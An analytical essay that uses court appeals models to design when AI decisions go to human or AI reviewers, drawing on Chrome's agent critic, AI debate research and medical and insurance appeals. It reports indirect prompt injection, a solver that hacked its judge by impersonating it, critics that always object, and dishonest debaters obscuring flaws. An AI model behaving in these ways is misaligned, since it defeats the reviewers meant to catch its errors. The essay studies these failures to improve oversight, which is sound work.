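# Which AI Decisions to Send to a Higher Reviewer: Lessons from Court Hierarchies

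## Why AI decisions need an escalation rule, and how courts are built

Organisations that let AI systems make decisions usually have someone check some of those decisions. Automated checks are cheap and can cover every decision, but skilled people are scarce and can review very few. The organisation therefore needs an escalation rule, which determines which decisions go to the scarcer and more capable reviewer. Courts have long used such rules, and lawyers, economists and political scientists have modelled and measured how they perform.

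Google's Chrome browser has a simple pipeline of this kind for its AI agent, which can run errands on the web, such as filling a shopping cart. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a planning model that reads web pages and proposes each next action. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks every proposed action against the user's stated goal and approves or vetoes it. The user can watch a log of the agent's steps but has to approve or reject only a few of them. The agent pauses for the user before it opens a banking or medical site, signs in with a stored password, completes a purchase or sends a message.

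Each level of decision-makers or reviewers in such a pipeline is a tier. Escalation means sending a decision from one tier to the next, and a trigger is whatever causes the escalation. In Chrome, the trigger is mostly a fixed list of sensitive sites and actions. Designers have to decide which few decisions the person at the top should see.

Sending every AI decision to a higher reviewer soon becomes impractical. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, notes that the number of items times the reviewer time each one needs cannot exceed the reviewer time available. When there are too many items, reviewers skip or skim some of them. Naito cites patent offices, where examiners whose promotion leaves them fewer hours per application search less, grant more, and grant patents of lower average validity. Hiring gives limited relief. If the review load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling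 capacity absorbs 2.6 years of growth.

### The tiers of a court system

Most court systems in the common-law world, where judges' rulings make up much of the law, have three tiers. In the US federal system, a case normally starts in a district court, which is a trial court that hears witnesses and establishes what happened. The courts of appeals are the next tier up and usually decide cases in panels of three judges. The Supreme Court is the top tier, and its nine justices hear cases together.

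The losing party at trial usually has an appeal of right, which the court of appeals must hear. The Supreme Court, by contrast, has discretionary review, which means it may take a case or turn it away. The Fifth Circuit Library notes an exception for a narrow class of cases, such as disputes between states.

Higher courts handle far fewer cases. The U.S. Supreme Court's *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025) counts 303,563 civil cases and 79,029 criminal defendants entering the district courts in the year to September 2025, and 41,824 filings in the regional courts of appeals. The Supreme Court received 3,856 filings in its 2024 term and heard argument in 73 cases. These figures don't follow a single set of cases upward, because the courts of appeals also take challenges to decisions by government agencies, and the Supreme Court also takes cases from state courts. The number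 of judges per case rises from one in the district courts to three in the courts of appeals and nine in the Supreme Court, so each Supreme Court review takes much more judicial time.

A court of appeals works only from the lower court's record of the case, without new evidence or witnesses, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website. The standard of review is how wrong a decision must look before the higher court will change it, and it varies with the question. Appeal judges generally decide points of law, such as what a statute means, for themselves. They generally let findings of fact, such as whether a driver ran a red light, stand unless they are "clearly erroneous", because only the trial court saw the witnesses. If the appeal judges find a mistake that matters, they can reverse the decision or remand the case, sending it back to the lower court for further proceedings.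 Kastellec (2017), in *The Judicial Hierarchy*, cautions that the line between fact and law is more rigid in theory than in practice.

Higher courts use these powers for error correction, which means fixing decisions that were wrong under an existing rule, and for law creation, which means making or changing rules that lower courts must apply in later cases. Courts of appeals do both, while the US Supreme Court, in Kastellec's account, mostly does law creation.

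A court that wants to correct errors should look for decisions that are probably wrong and harmful if so, while a court that wants to settle the law should look for questions that keep coming up and that lower courts answer inconsistently. The second court may learn a lot from a case that the lower court got right. Similarly, a supervisor at a company whose AI system handles refunds might review one refund because it looks mistaken, and another because nobody has decided what the policy means for a thousand similar requests. The rule derived next is for error correction only.

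### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose the lower tier has made a decision, and define:

- e: the chance that the decision is wrong
- a: the chance that the higher tier fixes a wrong decision
- b: the chance that the higher tier spoils a right one
- L: the loss from an error
- k: the cost of the review

Left alone, the decision carries an expected loss of eL. After a review, an error can remain in two ways. The decision was wrong and the reviewer failed to fix it, which has probability e(1 − a), or the decision was right and the reviewer spoiled it, which has probability (1 − e)b. So the expected cost with review is L × (e(1 − a) + (1 − e)b) + k. Comparing the two, escalation pays when

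L × (ea − (1 − e)b) > k

or, solved for e, when e exceeds (b + k/L) / (a + b).

Suppose a reviewer fixes 80% of wrong decisions and spoils 5% of right ones, each error causes a loss of 1,000, and each review costs 20. Review breaks even when e, the chance that a decision is wrong, is 0.07/0.85, or about 8.2%. If e is 20%, review reduces expected loss by 120, which is more than the 20 it costs. If e is 5%, review increases expected loss by 7.5, before counting its cost, because the reviewer spoils more right decisions than they fix wrong ones. With this reviewer, free review would still do harm whenever e is below about 5.9%.

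Zero is a poor default for b, because human overseers can introduce inaccuracies and biases of their own, according to evidence cited in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). The break-even depends heavily on the assumptions about the reviewer. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) in effect assumes a perfect reviewer (a = 1, b = 0), which puts the break-even at 2% with the same costs. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) models a weak AI agent that hands its task to a stronger one, which answers afresh and is right with a fixed probability. If that probability is 80%, a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, and the break-even rises to 22%.

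This gives a reason for the deference that appeal judges show to findings of fact. A reviewer who changes only clear errors misses more wrong decisions but spoils fewer right ones. Suppose deference lowers a from 0.8 to 0.6 and b from 0.05 to 0.01. The break-even falls to 4.9%, and the deferential reviewer does better than one who takes a fresh look on any decision that is less than about 17% likely to be wrong, but worse above that level.

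The values of a and k can also change. When reviewer time is the bottleneck, k should include the value of other reviews the reviewer could have done. And a may fall as the queue grows. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer of 125 coding-agent actions who is reliable for 25 reviews and then tires. Escalating every action let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while escalating 64% of actions let through 42%. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it on people, so the exact percentages mean little, but it is plausible that escalating fewer actions can catch more of the dangerous ones. Reviewers may also get worse over a longer period. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI wears down the skills that overseers need.

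### Stakes, and a probability nobody observes

The rule treats uncertainty (e) and stakes (L) as separate inputs, so a pipeline that escalates on low confidence alone ignores the stakes. With the reviewer above, a decision that is 30% likely to be wrong with 50 at stake should stay where it is, since review would save about 10 and cost 20. A decision that is 7% likely to be wrong with 10,000 at stake should go up, since review would save 95. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) describes a medical system in which layers of AI agents check one another's work and can call in a clinician. Its requests for human review often came with high confidence, and those with confidence above 0.90 mostly concerned cases the system rated high or critical risk.

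Using a single L is also a simplification, because the two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm. If reversing a right decision causes a loss of 100 and leaving a wrong one in place causes a loss of 1,000, the break-even in the worked example drops from 8.2% to 3.1%. This is probably part of why it makes sense for a browser to ask about every purchase, even if the agent seldom buys the wrong thing. Needlessly stopping a purchase is annoying, but an unwanted payment can be hard to undo.

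The harder problem is that nobody observes e, so someone has to estimate it, and the lower tier's own estimate is often poor. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models tasks such as predicting loan approvals and spotting toxic comments, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation decisions. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but under particular conditions it was anywhere from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. An escalation rule has to pick out individual cases, so an accurate average is of little use. The damaging cases are those where the model is wrong but confident, because a low estimate of e keeps them from being escalated. In Shaikh's analysis, the extra cost of escalating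 on an estimated probability likewise depends on how well calibrated the estimate is, meaning how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies.

### Why reversal rates mislead

Courts largely avoid estimating e. They leave the choice to the losing party, who often knows something about the case that the judges do not. This can work well as a filter, but it makes the results hard to read. Consider 1,000 decisions of which 50 are wrong:

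| Lower decision | Total | Appealed | Reversed | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50 | 30 | 27 | 23 |
| Right | 950 | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 49 | 28 | 24 |

The higher tier changes 28 of the 49 decisions it reviews, a reversal rate of 57%. Review lowers the error rate, meaning the share of all decisions that are wrong, from 5% to 2.4%. The lower tier is right 95% of the time, but an observer who saw only the appeals might conclude that it is wrong more often than right. The gap between the reversal rate and the initial error rate is a selection effect, because the reviewed cases were not chosen at random.

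The reversal rate can also change while the lower tier stays the same. Suppose appeals become cheaper, and 170 people with rightly decided cases appeal instead of 19. If the higher tier is as accurate as before, it reverses the same 27 wrong decisions and about 9 right ones. The reversal rate falls to 18%, which looks like an improvement in the lower tier, but the final error rate rises from 2.4% to 3.2% because the higher tier reverses more right decisions.

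Of the 24 wrong decisions that remained, 20 were never appealed, so no reviewer saw them. Naito observes that institutions respond to the errors they detect, so undetected errors can pile up uncorrected. A random sample of all 1,000 decisions would give a fairer picture of the lower tier, but reviewers would spend most of their time on decisions that were fine.

The distortion is worse under one-sided review, which reaches only one kind of outcome and so never corrects errors of the other kind. In US criminal trials, a convicted defendant may appeal but the government may not appeal an acquittal, so appeals can undo wrongful convictions but not wrongful acquittals. Criminal law does this deliberately, as a choice about which mistake is worse, but an AI pipeline can end up with one-sided review by accident. Say the 50 wrong decisions are 10 wrong refusals and 40 wrong approvals, and only people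 who were refused can appeal. Even a flawless reviewer who saw every refusal would leave the 40 wrong approvals in place. If the developers also retrained the system on its reversals, they would be correcting it only for being too strict.

### Judges as a team and judges as agents

So far we have treated a wrong decision as a mistake that the lower tier would have wanted to avoid. Scholars of courts call this the team view. In Kastellec's summary, all judges in the hierarchy share the same aims but have limited time and information, and the problem is how to organise their work so that they decide as few cases as possible wrongly. Tiers help because they let judges specialise and let the system concentrate effort on the cases that matter most for later ones.

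The agency view assumes that judges want different things. It borrows the principal-agent relationship from economics, in which a principal delegates work to an agent who may have other aims. In this view, an error is a lower judge's deliberate choice to follow a personal preference instead of the higher court's rule. The Supreme Court cannot cut a disobedient judge's pay or threaten dismissal, and it reviews a tiny fraction of cases. Studies still find widespread compliance, which agency models usually explain by assuming that judges dislike being reversed.

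Kastellec treats the two views as suited to different questions, but the design of an escalation rule depends heavily on which one fits. In a team, a lower tier's report that it is unsure is honest evidence about e, even if badly calibrated. An agent that wants its decision to stand has a reason to report confidence, so the trigger for escalation has to come from elsewhere, such as the losing party, a suspicious pattern of outcomes or a random draw.

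AI pipelines can have both problems at once. A planning model that misreads a delivery date has made a team member's mistake. If it instead follows hostile instructions hidden in a web page (an attack known as indirect prompt injection), it is in effect working for the attacker, and a reviewer should give its confidence little weight. Chrome's designers guard against this by showing the critic only metadata about each proposed action and none of the raw web content, so that text on a malicious page cannot reach the critic directly. The critic therefore has less information about the page than the planner it is checking, much as appeal judges know less about the witnesses than the trial judge did.

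## Appeals brought by the losing side

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, explains in economic terms why letting the losing party decide whether to appeal can work. An appeals process can lead losing parties to act on what they know about whether the court got their case wrong. The higher court then hears a small share of all cases, and most of those are ones the lower court got wrong.

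A supplier who loses a contract dispute knows whether the goods arrived, while the court has only paperwork and witnesses. Appealing costs money, so the supplier will appeal only if the expected gain is larger than the cost. A useful appeals court reverses wrong decisions more often than right ones, so an appeal is worth more to a supplier who delivered than to one who didn't. If the cost of appealing is between those two values, only losers who should have won will appeal.

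Suppose reversal is worth 100 to the loser, and the higher tier is the reviewer from the earlier example, who fixes 80% of wrong decisions and spoils 5% of right ones. An appeal is then worth 80 to a wronged loser and 5 to a "rightful loser", whose case the court decided correctly. If an appeal costs 20, only wronged losers will appeal. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment* (1996) explains what to do when the cost is not between 5 and 80. If an appeal costs only 2, every loser will appeal, but adding a fee between 3 and 78 will deter rightful losers without deterring wronged ones. If it costs 90, nobody will appeal, but a subsidy between 10 and 85 will lead only wronged losers to appeal.

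Whoever sets the fee needs to know roughly how accurate the higher tier is and how much is at stake, but not which losers were wronged. A single fee works less well when stakes vary. If the fee is 20, a party who rightly lost with 2,000 at stake will pay it for a 5% chance of reversal, which is worth 100, while a party who wrongly lost with 20 at stake will not pay it even for an 80% chance, which is worth only 16.

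### Why not review at random, or improve the first tier?

Kastellec notes that in Shavell's model, relying on litigants is better than reviewing decisions at random. Take the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong. If the losing side appeals every wrong decision and no correct ones, the higher tier hears 50 cases and fixes 40 errors. If it reviews 50 cases at random instead, it will see about 2.5 wrong decisions and fix 2 of them, but wrongly overturn about 2.4 correct ones, doing slightly more harm than good. Reviewing all 1,000 would fix the same 40 errors, but it would take 20 times as many reviews as the appeals and create about 48 new errors.

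The other alternative is to make fewer mistakes at the first tier. Shavell argues that a better trial costs more in every case, while an appeals court costs money only in the cases it hears. With perfect sorting, appeals cost ek per decision, where e is the error rate and k is the total cost per appeal. An improvement to the first tier that prevented the same errors would be worth making only if it cost less than that. If an appeal costs 20, the limit is 1 per decision at an error rate of 5% and 8 at an error rate of 40%, so a bad first tier is more likely to be worth improving directly.

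This comparison probably has a different result for AI, because a developer can pay once to train a better model and use it for every decision, whereas a court has to pay for a longer trial each time. The case for appeals is strongest where the first tier is already fairly good and further improvement is expensive.

### The judge who simply reverses

Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, raised two objections. The smaller is that Shavell lets losers choose whether to appeal but takes the cases that reach trial as given. If plaintiffs also sorted themselves by choosing whether to sue, trial courts could use that too, and appeals would add less. Shavell replied that a trial judge who always found for the plaintiff for this reason could still get the damages wrong.

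The larger objection is that if only wronged losers appeal, a judge who knows this can reverse every appealed decision without opening the file. Rightful losers would then gain as much from appealing as wronged ones, so no fee would deter only the rightful losers. Once they start to appeal, judges can no longer infer from an appeal that the original decision was wrong. Schwartz doubted that the resulting game had any stable outcome.

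Shavell had anticipated the problem in the 1995 article and proposed that procedural rules forbid judges to draw the inference. Schwartz answered that such a rule is not credible, because once an appeal has arrived, a judge who wants the right result does better by breaking the rule. In reply, Shavell reported that the teachers of civil procedure he had asked agreed that citing the fact of an appeal as a reason for a ruling would look unseemly and might be grounds for reversal.

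Schwartz seems right about the incentives, and Shavell about how courts behave. Judges have to give reasons for their rulings, and the fact that the loser appealed is not an acceptable one. The designer of an AI pipeline could enforce this rule more firmly than a court can, by removing any sign that a decision is under appeal before the reviewer sees it. A reviewer who received only appeals would soon guess that they were appeals, so the designer would also have to mix in randomly chosen decisions, which would take some extra reviewer time.

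### How accurate the appeals court has to be

Charles Cameron of Princeton and Lewis Kornhauser of New York University took the opposite approach and let judges draw the inference. Cameron and Kornhauser (2006), in *Appeals Mechanisms, Litigant Selection, and the Structure of Judicial Hierarchies*, take the team view, in which all judges want cases to come out right. After the trial both litigants know who should have won. The trial judge may not, and in that case rules for the side that is more likely to be right. Define:

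- c: the cost of an appeal to the loser
- d: the amount at stake
- p: the chance that the appeals court learns the truth

An appeals court that learns the truth rules accordingly. If it learns nothing, it reverses, on the assumption that only a wronged loser would have appealed. A rightful loser can therefore win only when the court learns nothing, so an appeal is worth (1 − p)d to them, and they stay away when

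(1 − p)d < c, that is, when p > 1 − c/d.

Wronged losers are certain to win on appeal, so they appeal whenever d is larger than c. Above the threshold, then, every error is appealed and corrected, even though the court sometimes cannot tell who is right. This also answers Schwartz's doubt, because the judge may rely on the fact of an appeal as long as a real inquiry comes first and succeeds often enough to deter losers who were not wronged.

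With 100 at stake, the court can deter everyone who rightly lost from appealing only if it learns the truth more than 90% of the time when an appeal costs 10, or more than 70% of the time when it costs 30. Below that threshold, some rightful losers appeal too. If none of them did, the court would reverse every case in which it couldn't learn the truth, so they would have gained by appealing. If all of them did, the court would stop reversing those unresolved cases, and they would have wasted their money. So just enough of them appeal that an unresolved case is equally likely to be justified or not, and the court reverses some of these cases.

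The table shows this calculation for 100 cases in which the trial judge could not find the truth and ruled for the side more likely to be right. The judge was correct in 75 cases and wrong in 25.

| Cost of appeal (c) | Chance court learns truth (p) | Appeals | Reversals | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
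| 30 | 0.95 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 50 | 30 | 10 |

Cameron and Kornhauser assume that p depends on caseload, since a judge with more cases has less time to find the truth in each. Suppose appeals cost 10 and a busy year lowers p from 0.95 to 0.80. The number of appeals doubles, because rightful losers now find it worthwhile to appeal. The extra cases leave less time for each one, and if p then falls to 0.60, the errors double as well. Overload can therefore lead to more overload, and this begins abruptly when p crosses the threshold at which rightful losers start to appeal.

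A cost of 30 would have kept the court safe at p = 0.80. Once p is below both thresholds, the higher cost changes the mix of errors but no longer reduces their total. At p = 0.60, the court with cheap appeals leaves 7.5 wrong decisions uncorrected and overturns 2.5 right ones, while the court with expensive appeals leaves 2.5 wrong decisions uncorrected and overturns 7.5 right ones.

The reversal rate is misleading here too. It is 100% in the three rows where no errors remain at the end and between 40% and 60% in the others. A manager who took a high reversal rate as a sign of failure would therefore rate those three rows the worst, even though the system worked perfectly in them.

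### A third tier that hears almost nothing

Adding another court above the appeals court removes the problem, at least in the model. Suppose a rightful loser appeals and the middle court wrongly reverses. The original winner, now a wronged loser, knows the reversal was wrong and will appeal to the top court, which will restore the first decision. The rightful loser expects this and doesn't appeal. Only wronged losers go to the middle court. It reverses the decisions against them, and their opponents have no reason to appeal further.

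The top court therefore hears no cases, so it would have ample time for any that did arrive. This makes its p high and its threat to correct mistakes credible. The result holds however inaccurate the lower courts are. Since three tiers already remove every error, a fourth would add nothing, which is consistent with the three-tier structure of most common-law systems.

Real courts fit this account less closely than it suggests. The threat works only if the top court will hear a winner whom the middle court has wronged. The US Supreme Court turns away nearly all the cases brought to it, so it can hardly deter ordinary bad appeals. Shavell (2010) later modelled when a court should grant permission before hearing an appeal in full. An AI pipeline that relied on the same threat would need a top reviewer who is idle most of the time but must take the case when called, and organisations may find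 it hard to justify the budget for one.

### When one side doesn't know, or can't fight

Bad appeals are discouraged only if the winner also knows the truth. *Decision Rules in a Judicial Hierarchy* (Cameron and Kornhauser, 2005) considers a case in which only the defendant is sure to know it. For example, a hospital might know whether a nurse gave the wrong dose, while the patient may never find out. If the hospital rightly loses and then wins a mistaken reversal, the patient may not realise the reversal was wrong and may let it stand. That makes an appeal worth trying even when the hospital rightly lost.

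Let θ be the chance that the patient knows the truth. If the middle court reverses whenever it learns nothing, a bad appeal benefits the hospital only when neither the court nor the patient knows the truth, so its expected value is (1 − p)(1 − θ)d. With c = 10, d = 100 and a middle court that learns the truth half the time (p = 0.5), the patient must know the truth at least 80% of the time to deter the hospital from bringing a bad appeal.

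Cameron and Kornhauser found that courts can also reach zero errors by ruling against the party who knows the truth. When the trial court and the middle court can't find the truth, they hold the hospital liable, even if they think it probably isn't. The hospital then appeals only when it was wronged, so its appeal reveals what it knows. This works under fairly general conditions, but the top court now has cases to hear. Suppose the defendant is innocent in 400 of 1,000 cases, and each lower court learns the truth half the time. The trial court wrongly holds 200 defendants liable, the middle court clears 100 of them, and the other 100 appeal to the top court. Better lower courts would reduce that number, so their quality matters again.

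A company could use the same rule for AI decisions on expense claims. The employee knows whether the dinner was with a client, so a system that can't tell should refuse the claim and let the employee appeal. But every honest employee with an unclear receipt then has to go through an appeal, and the errors disappear only if all of them appeal. Records from medicine and health insurance can test that assumption. Even people who know they were wronged may not appeal. Hylton and Kim (2026), in *The Economics of Appeals*, model what litigants believe about their prospects, and find that if losers are pessimistic enough, higher courts will correct few errors. They also find that plaintiffs in civil cases tend to be reluctant to appeal, while defendants tend to be inclined to.

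Shavell (2006) argued that the threat of appeal makes lower judges decide better, but *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert 2019) shows how it can make them decide worse when litigants have unequal resources. In Hübert's model, the loser has to search for an error that will persuade the appeals court, and richer litigants can search harder. A trial judge who dislikes reversal but has no bias of their own may then favour the richer side, because it is more likely to win a reversal if it loses at trial. Judges may also put less effort into a case when they expect an appeal to correct their mistakes. Hübert points out that Cameron and Kornhauser's models avoid the bias by assuming either that litigants are equally well informed or that judges don't mind reversal. Neither assumption is very realistic. In US federal civil cases filed in 2016, about 25% of plaintiffs had no lawyer, compared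 with about 3% of defendants.

The same bias could arise in an AI system if its developers trained it to avoid reversals. It could lower its reversal rate by being accurate, or by deciding in favor of customers who are likely to complain.

### AI decisions with no informed loser

The appeal models fit some AI decisions quite well. When an AI system refuses a customer a refund, the customer learns of the refusal, knows whether the product was faulty, and has a reason to object. Many other decisions leave no one in that position. A rejected job applicant may learn of the outcome but doesn't know how the system ranked the other candidates. When a system approves a fraudulent refund, the customer has no reason to object and the company doesn't notice. When a coding agent introduces a security hole, nobody loses anything until an attacker finds it, perhaps months later.

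Where no informed loser exists, a designer can try to create one. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge alone. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the models for winning. The researchers proved that a judge with little computing power can in principle settle much harder problems this way if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

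*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One model writes a large code change, and a second model, the critic, claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step, a call to a software library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the live system runs a different version. A person can now settle the argument by checking a version number, without reading the code change.

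In the appeal models, debate is a way to raise p. The judge at the top is less capable than the parties, whereas in courts the higher tier is meant to be more accurate. The hope is that the parties will narrow the dispute until even a weak judge can learn the truth. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) gives a theoretical result suggesting that the judge may need to inspect very little of the debate, which would suit a pipeline with little human time available.

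### Losers who know they were wronged but can't show where

The original scheme is vulnerable to the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into many hard ones, only one of which hides a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is practically impossible. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and assert that no range contains one. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which. Cameron and Kornhauser's litigants don't face this difficulty, because a court can in principle verify what they know.

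Prover-estimator debate changes who has to find the mistake. A prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, only states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim until the last round, when a human judges one small question. If Alice said "too low", she gains the truth value (1 or 0) minus Bob's estimate, and Bob loses the same amount.

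Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither player can find it. Bob rates each at 90%. If Alice picks one and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can say that the whole argument fails without pointing to the flaw. This is much like the rule of deciding against the hospital when the court can't find the truth, because in both, the side making the claim must show that the doubt is misplaced.

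Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice from winning with about as much computation as she uses. An honest Alice can win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts create only small doubts about the conclusion. Formally, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a modest number. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, the claim that most of them did has a ρ of 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100. The protocol rejects true conclusions supported only by unstable arguments, so it errs towards rejection. A July 2026 revision corrected the main theorem's definition of stability.

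Training may also be difficult. The reward that the theorem guarantees to an honest Alice shrinks by a factor of ρ with every level of subclaims. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, it is 1/256, which could easily be too small to distinguish from the noise in a training run.

### What the experiments found

The appeal models need an objector who knows more than the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with a set-up in which only the proposer argued, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in the three pairings of models where the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones.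 It made no difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge. This is what Shavell's argument would predict, though five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

The judges in the two failed pairings also behaved rather like Schwartz's judge, treating the critic's view as testimony and checking less for themselves. With one pair of OpenAI models, when there was no critic, the judge had verified the solution in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts examined, but when there was one, that fell to 16% to 31%. Relying on an objection makes sense when only losers who should have won object, but these critics were no better informed than the judge. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

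Most debate designs have no equivalent of the expense of bringing an appeal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to act as the critic, with a weaker model as the judge. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because conceding earned it almost nothing and objecting carried no penalty. In Cameron and Kornhauser's formula, a c of zero puts the threshold at 1, so only a perfect judge could discourage bad objections. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length, which swayed the judge.

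The training still worked when the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting text that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held up. So objections can help a judge even when they come in every case. But this judge was a cheap model that looked at every solution anyway. If the judge were a person, a critic that always objects would send them every case, and the designer would still need a way to choose which ones to review.

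A penalty for each objection might fix this. Suppose a critic earned nothing for staying silent, lost c whenever it objected, and gained d if the objection succeeded. It would then do best to object only when its chance of success was above c/d. Kenton and colleagues penalised critiques that ran over the limit but did not penalise objecting itself. Their preliminary runs that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, so getting the incentives right may take some work.

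The models also depend on a judge who reverses errors more often than correct decisions, and the evidence for this is mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge claims about unfamiliar technologies before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single advocate did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), most human judges sided with the debater whose case contained a bias.

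An accuracy of 57.6% is well short of what the two-tier model requires. As a rough estimate, suppose the judges learned the truth in some cases and guessed at random in the rest. They would then have learned the truth in about 15% of cases, and an objection would have to cost 85% of the amount at stake to deter unjustified ones. These judges were amateurs working on topics chosen to be unfamiliar, so trained reviewers would presumably do better.

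An artificial opponent may also have the same blind spots as the system it criticises, especially when the two are the same model, as in the DeepMind experiment. It usually works from the same file, too. A customer who writes in to say that the parcel never arrived adds a fact that two models debating the delivery record could not have supplied.

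## Human review only on appeal in medicine and health insurance

Usually, a person checks a medical AI system's output before it takes effect. In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) suggest instead that the system should decide alone, and that a person should review its decision only if someone affected appeals, such as the patient, a relative, a doctor or an insurer. They call this "human-on-appeal". They base the proposal partly on the fact that patients often know things about themselves that the system doesn't.

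One of their examples is the allocation of donated kidneys. An algorithm that ranks patients may sensibly count the distance between donor and recipient. But Hawaii is so far from the mainland that an organ takes unusually long to arrive, and a human reviewer might decide that this justifies a different outcome. Psychologists call this kind of fact a "broken-leg cue", meaning one that can settle a case but is too rare for the model to include. The term comes from Paul Meehl's example of a model that predicts a professor will go to the cinema but doesn't account for the leg the professor has just broken.

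Hawaii is an imperfect example because every patient there has the same problem, and the designers could add it to the algorithm after one or two appeals. Cohen and colleagues still count this as a benefit, since designers can learn from appeals which variables their model lacks. A harder problem is that giving a kidney to a patient who appeals takes it from another patient, who may never hear of the appeal. A donated kidney also keeps for only a day or two, so an appeal would probably have to concern a patient's priority on the waiting list rather than a particular organ.

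The most obvious reason for the proposal is cost, since reviewers would see only appealed cases. Another is that human review can make good decisions worse. Cohen and colleagues cite research in which people judged less reliably than algorithms, or let irrelevant information about a case bias them. The break-even rule implies that checking every output of an accurate system can do more harm than good, whereas appeals are supposed to pick out the decisions likely to be wrong.

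The proposal would also give patients a say in which decisions a human reviews. Some fertility clinics use AI to help choose which embryo to implant. A young patient who can afford another round of treatment may be happy to let the system decide, but an older patient may badly want to put the case to an embryologist, because a rejected embryo may be the last chance of a child.

### Choices in designing the appeal

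Cohen and colleagues would vary the standard of review with the question. The AI may well be better than the reviewer at judging whether a spot on an X-ray needs a closer look, so the reviewer should correct only clear errors. But people should decide afresh whether the model is unfair or leaves out something important.

One example of unfairness is an algorithm that used patients' past health costs to estimate their health needs. Black patients tended to have lower costs at the same level of need, so the algorithm recommended less help for them. A reviewer with one patient's file could easily miss this, but might see the pattern across hundreds of files. This is a reason to pool similar appeals and send them to specialists, as the US does by sending patent appeals to a single court. Hospitals that use the same AI system could share one review body. However, they might then have to share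 patient data, and the body might not know how each hospital had adapted the system.

Cohen and colleagues leave open whether to discourage or encourage appeals. A designer could charge a fee, penalise frivolous appeals or let reviewers turn cases away. If poorer patients appeal too rarely, the designer could provide free "appeal assistants", modelled on public defenders, or pay people who appeal and win. The choice depends on how well people can judge the merits of their own cases. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence comparing these designs.

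### Most patients who are refused do not appeal

US health insurance is a large test of whether wronged people appeal. Insurers often require doctors to get approval before giving a treatment, which is called prior authorization. The fullest figures are for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Staff and software both take part in these decisions, and their roles aren't separated in the data, so the figures are better evidence of how patients behave than of how accurate AI is.

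KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 7.7% of requests (4.1 million). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials (about 470,000), and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those (about 380,000).

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 insurers denied 12% of standard, non-urgent requests and reversed 67% of the denials that patients appealed. These are averages for six large insurers, weighted by enrolment, so they are not directly comparable with the 2024 figures. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so 11.5% remains the latest figure for the share of denials appealed.

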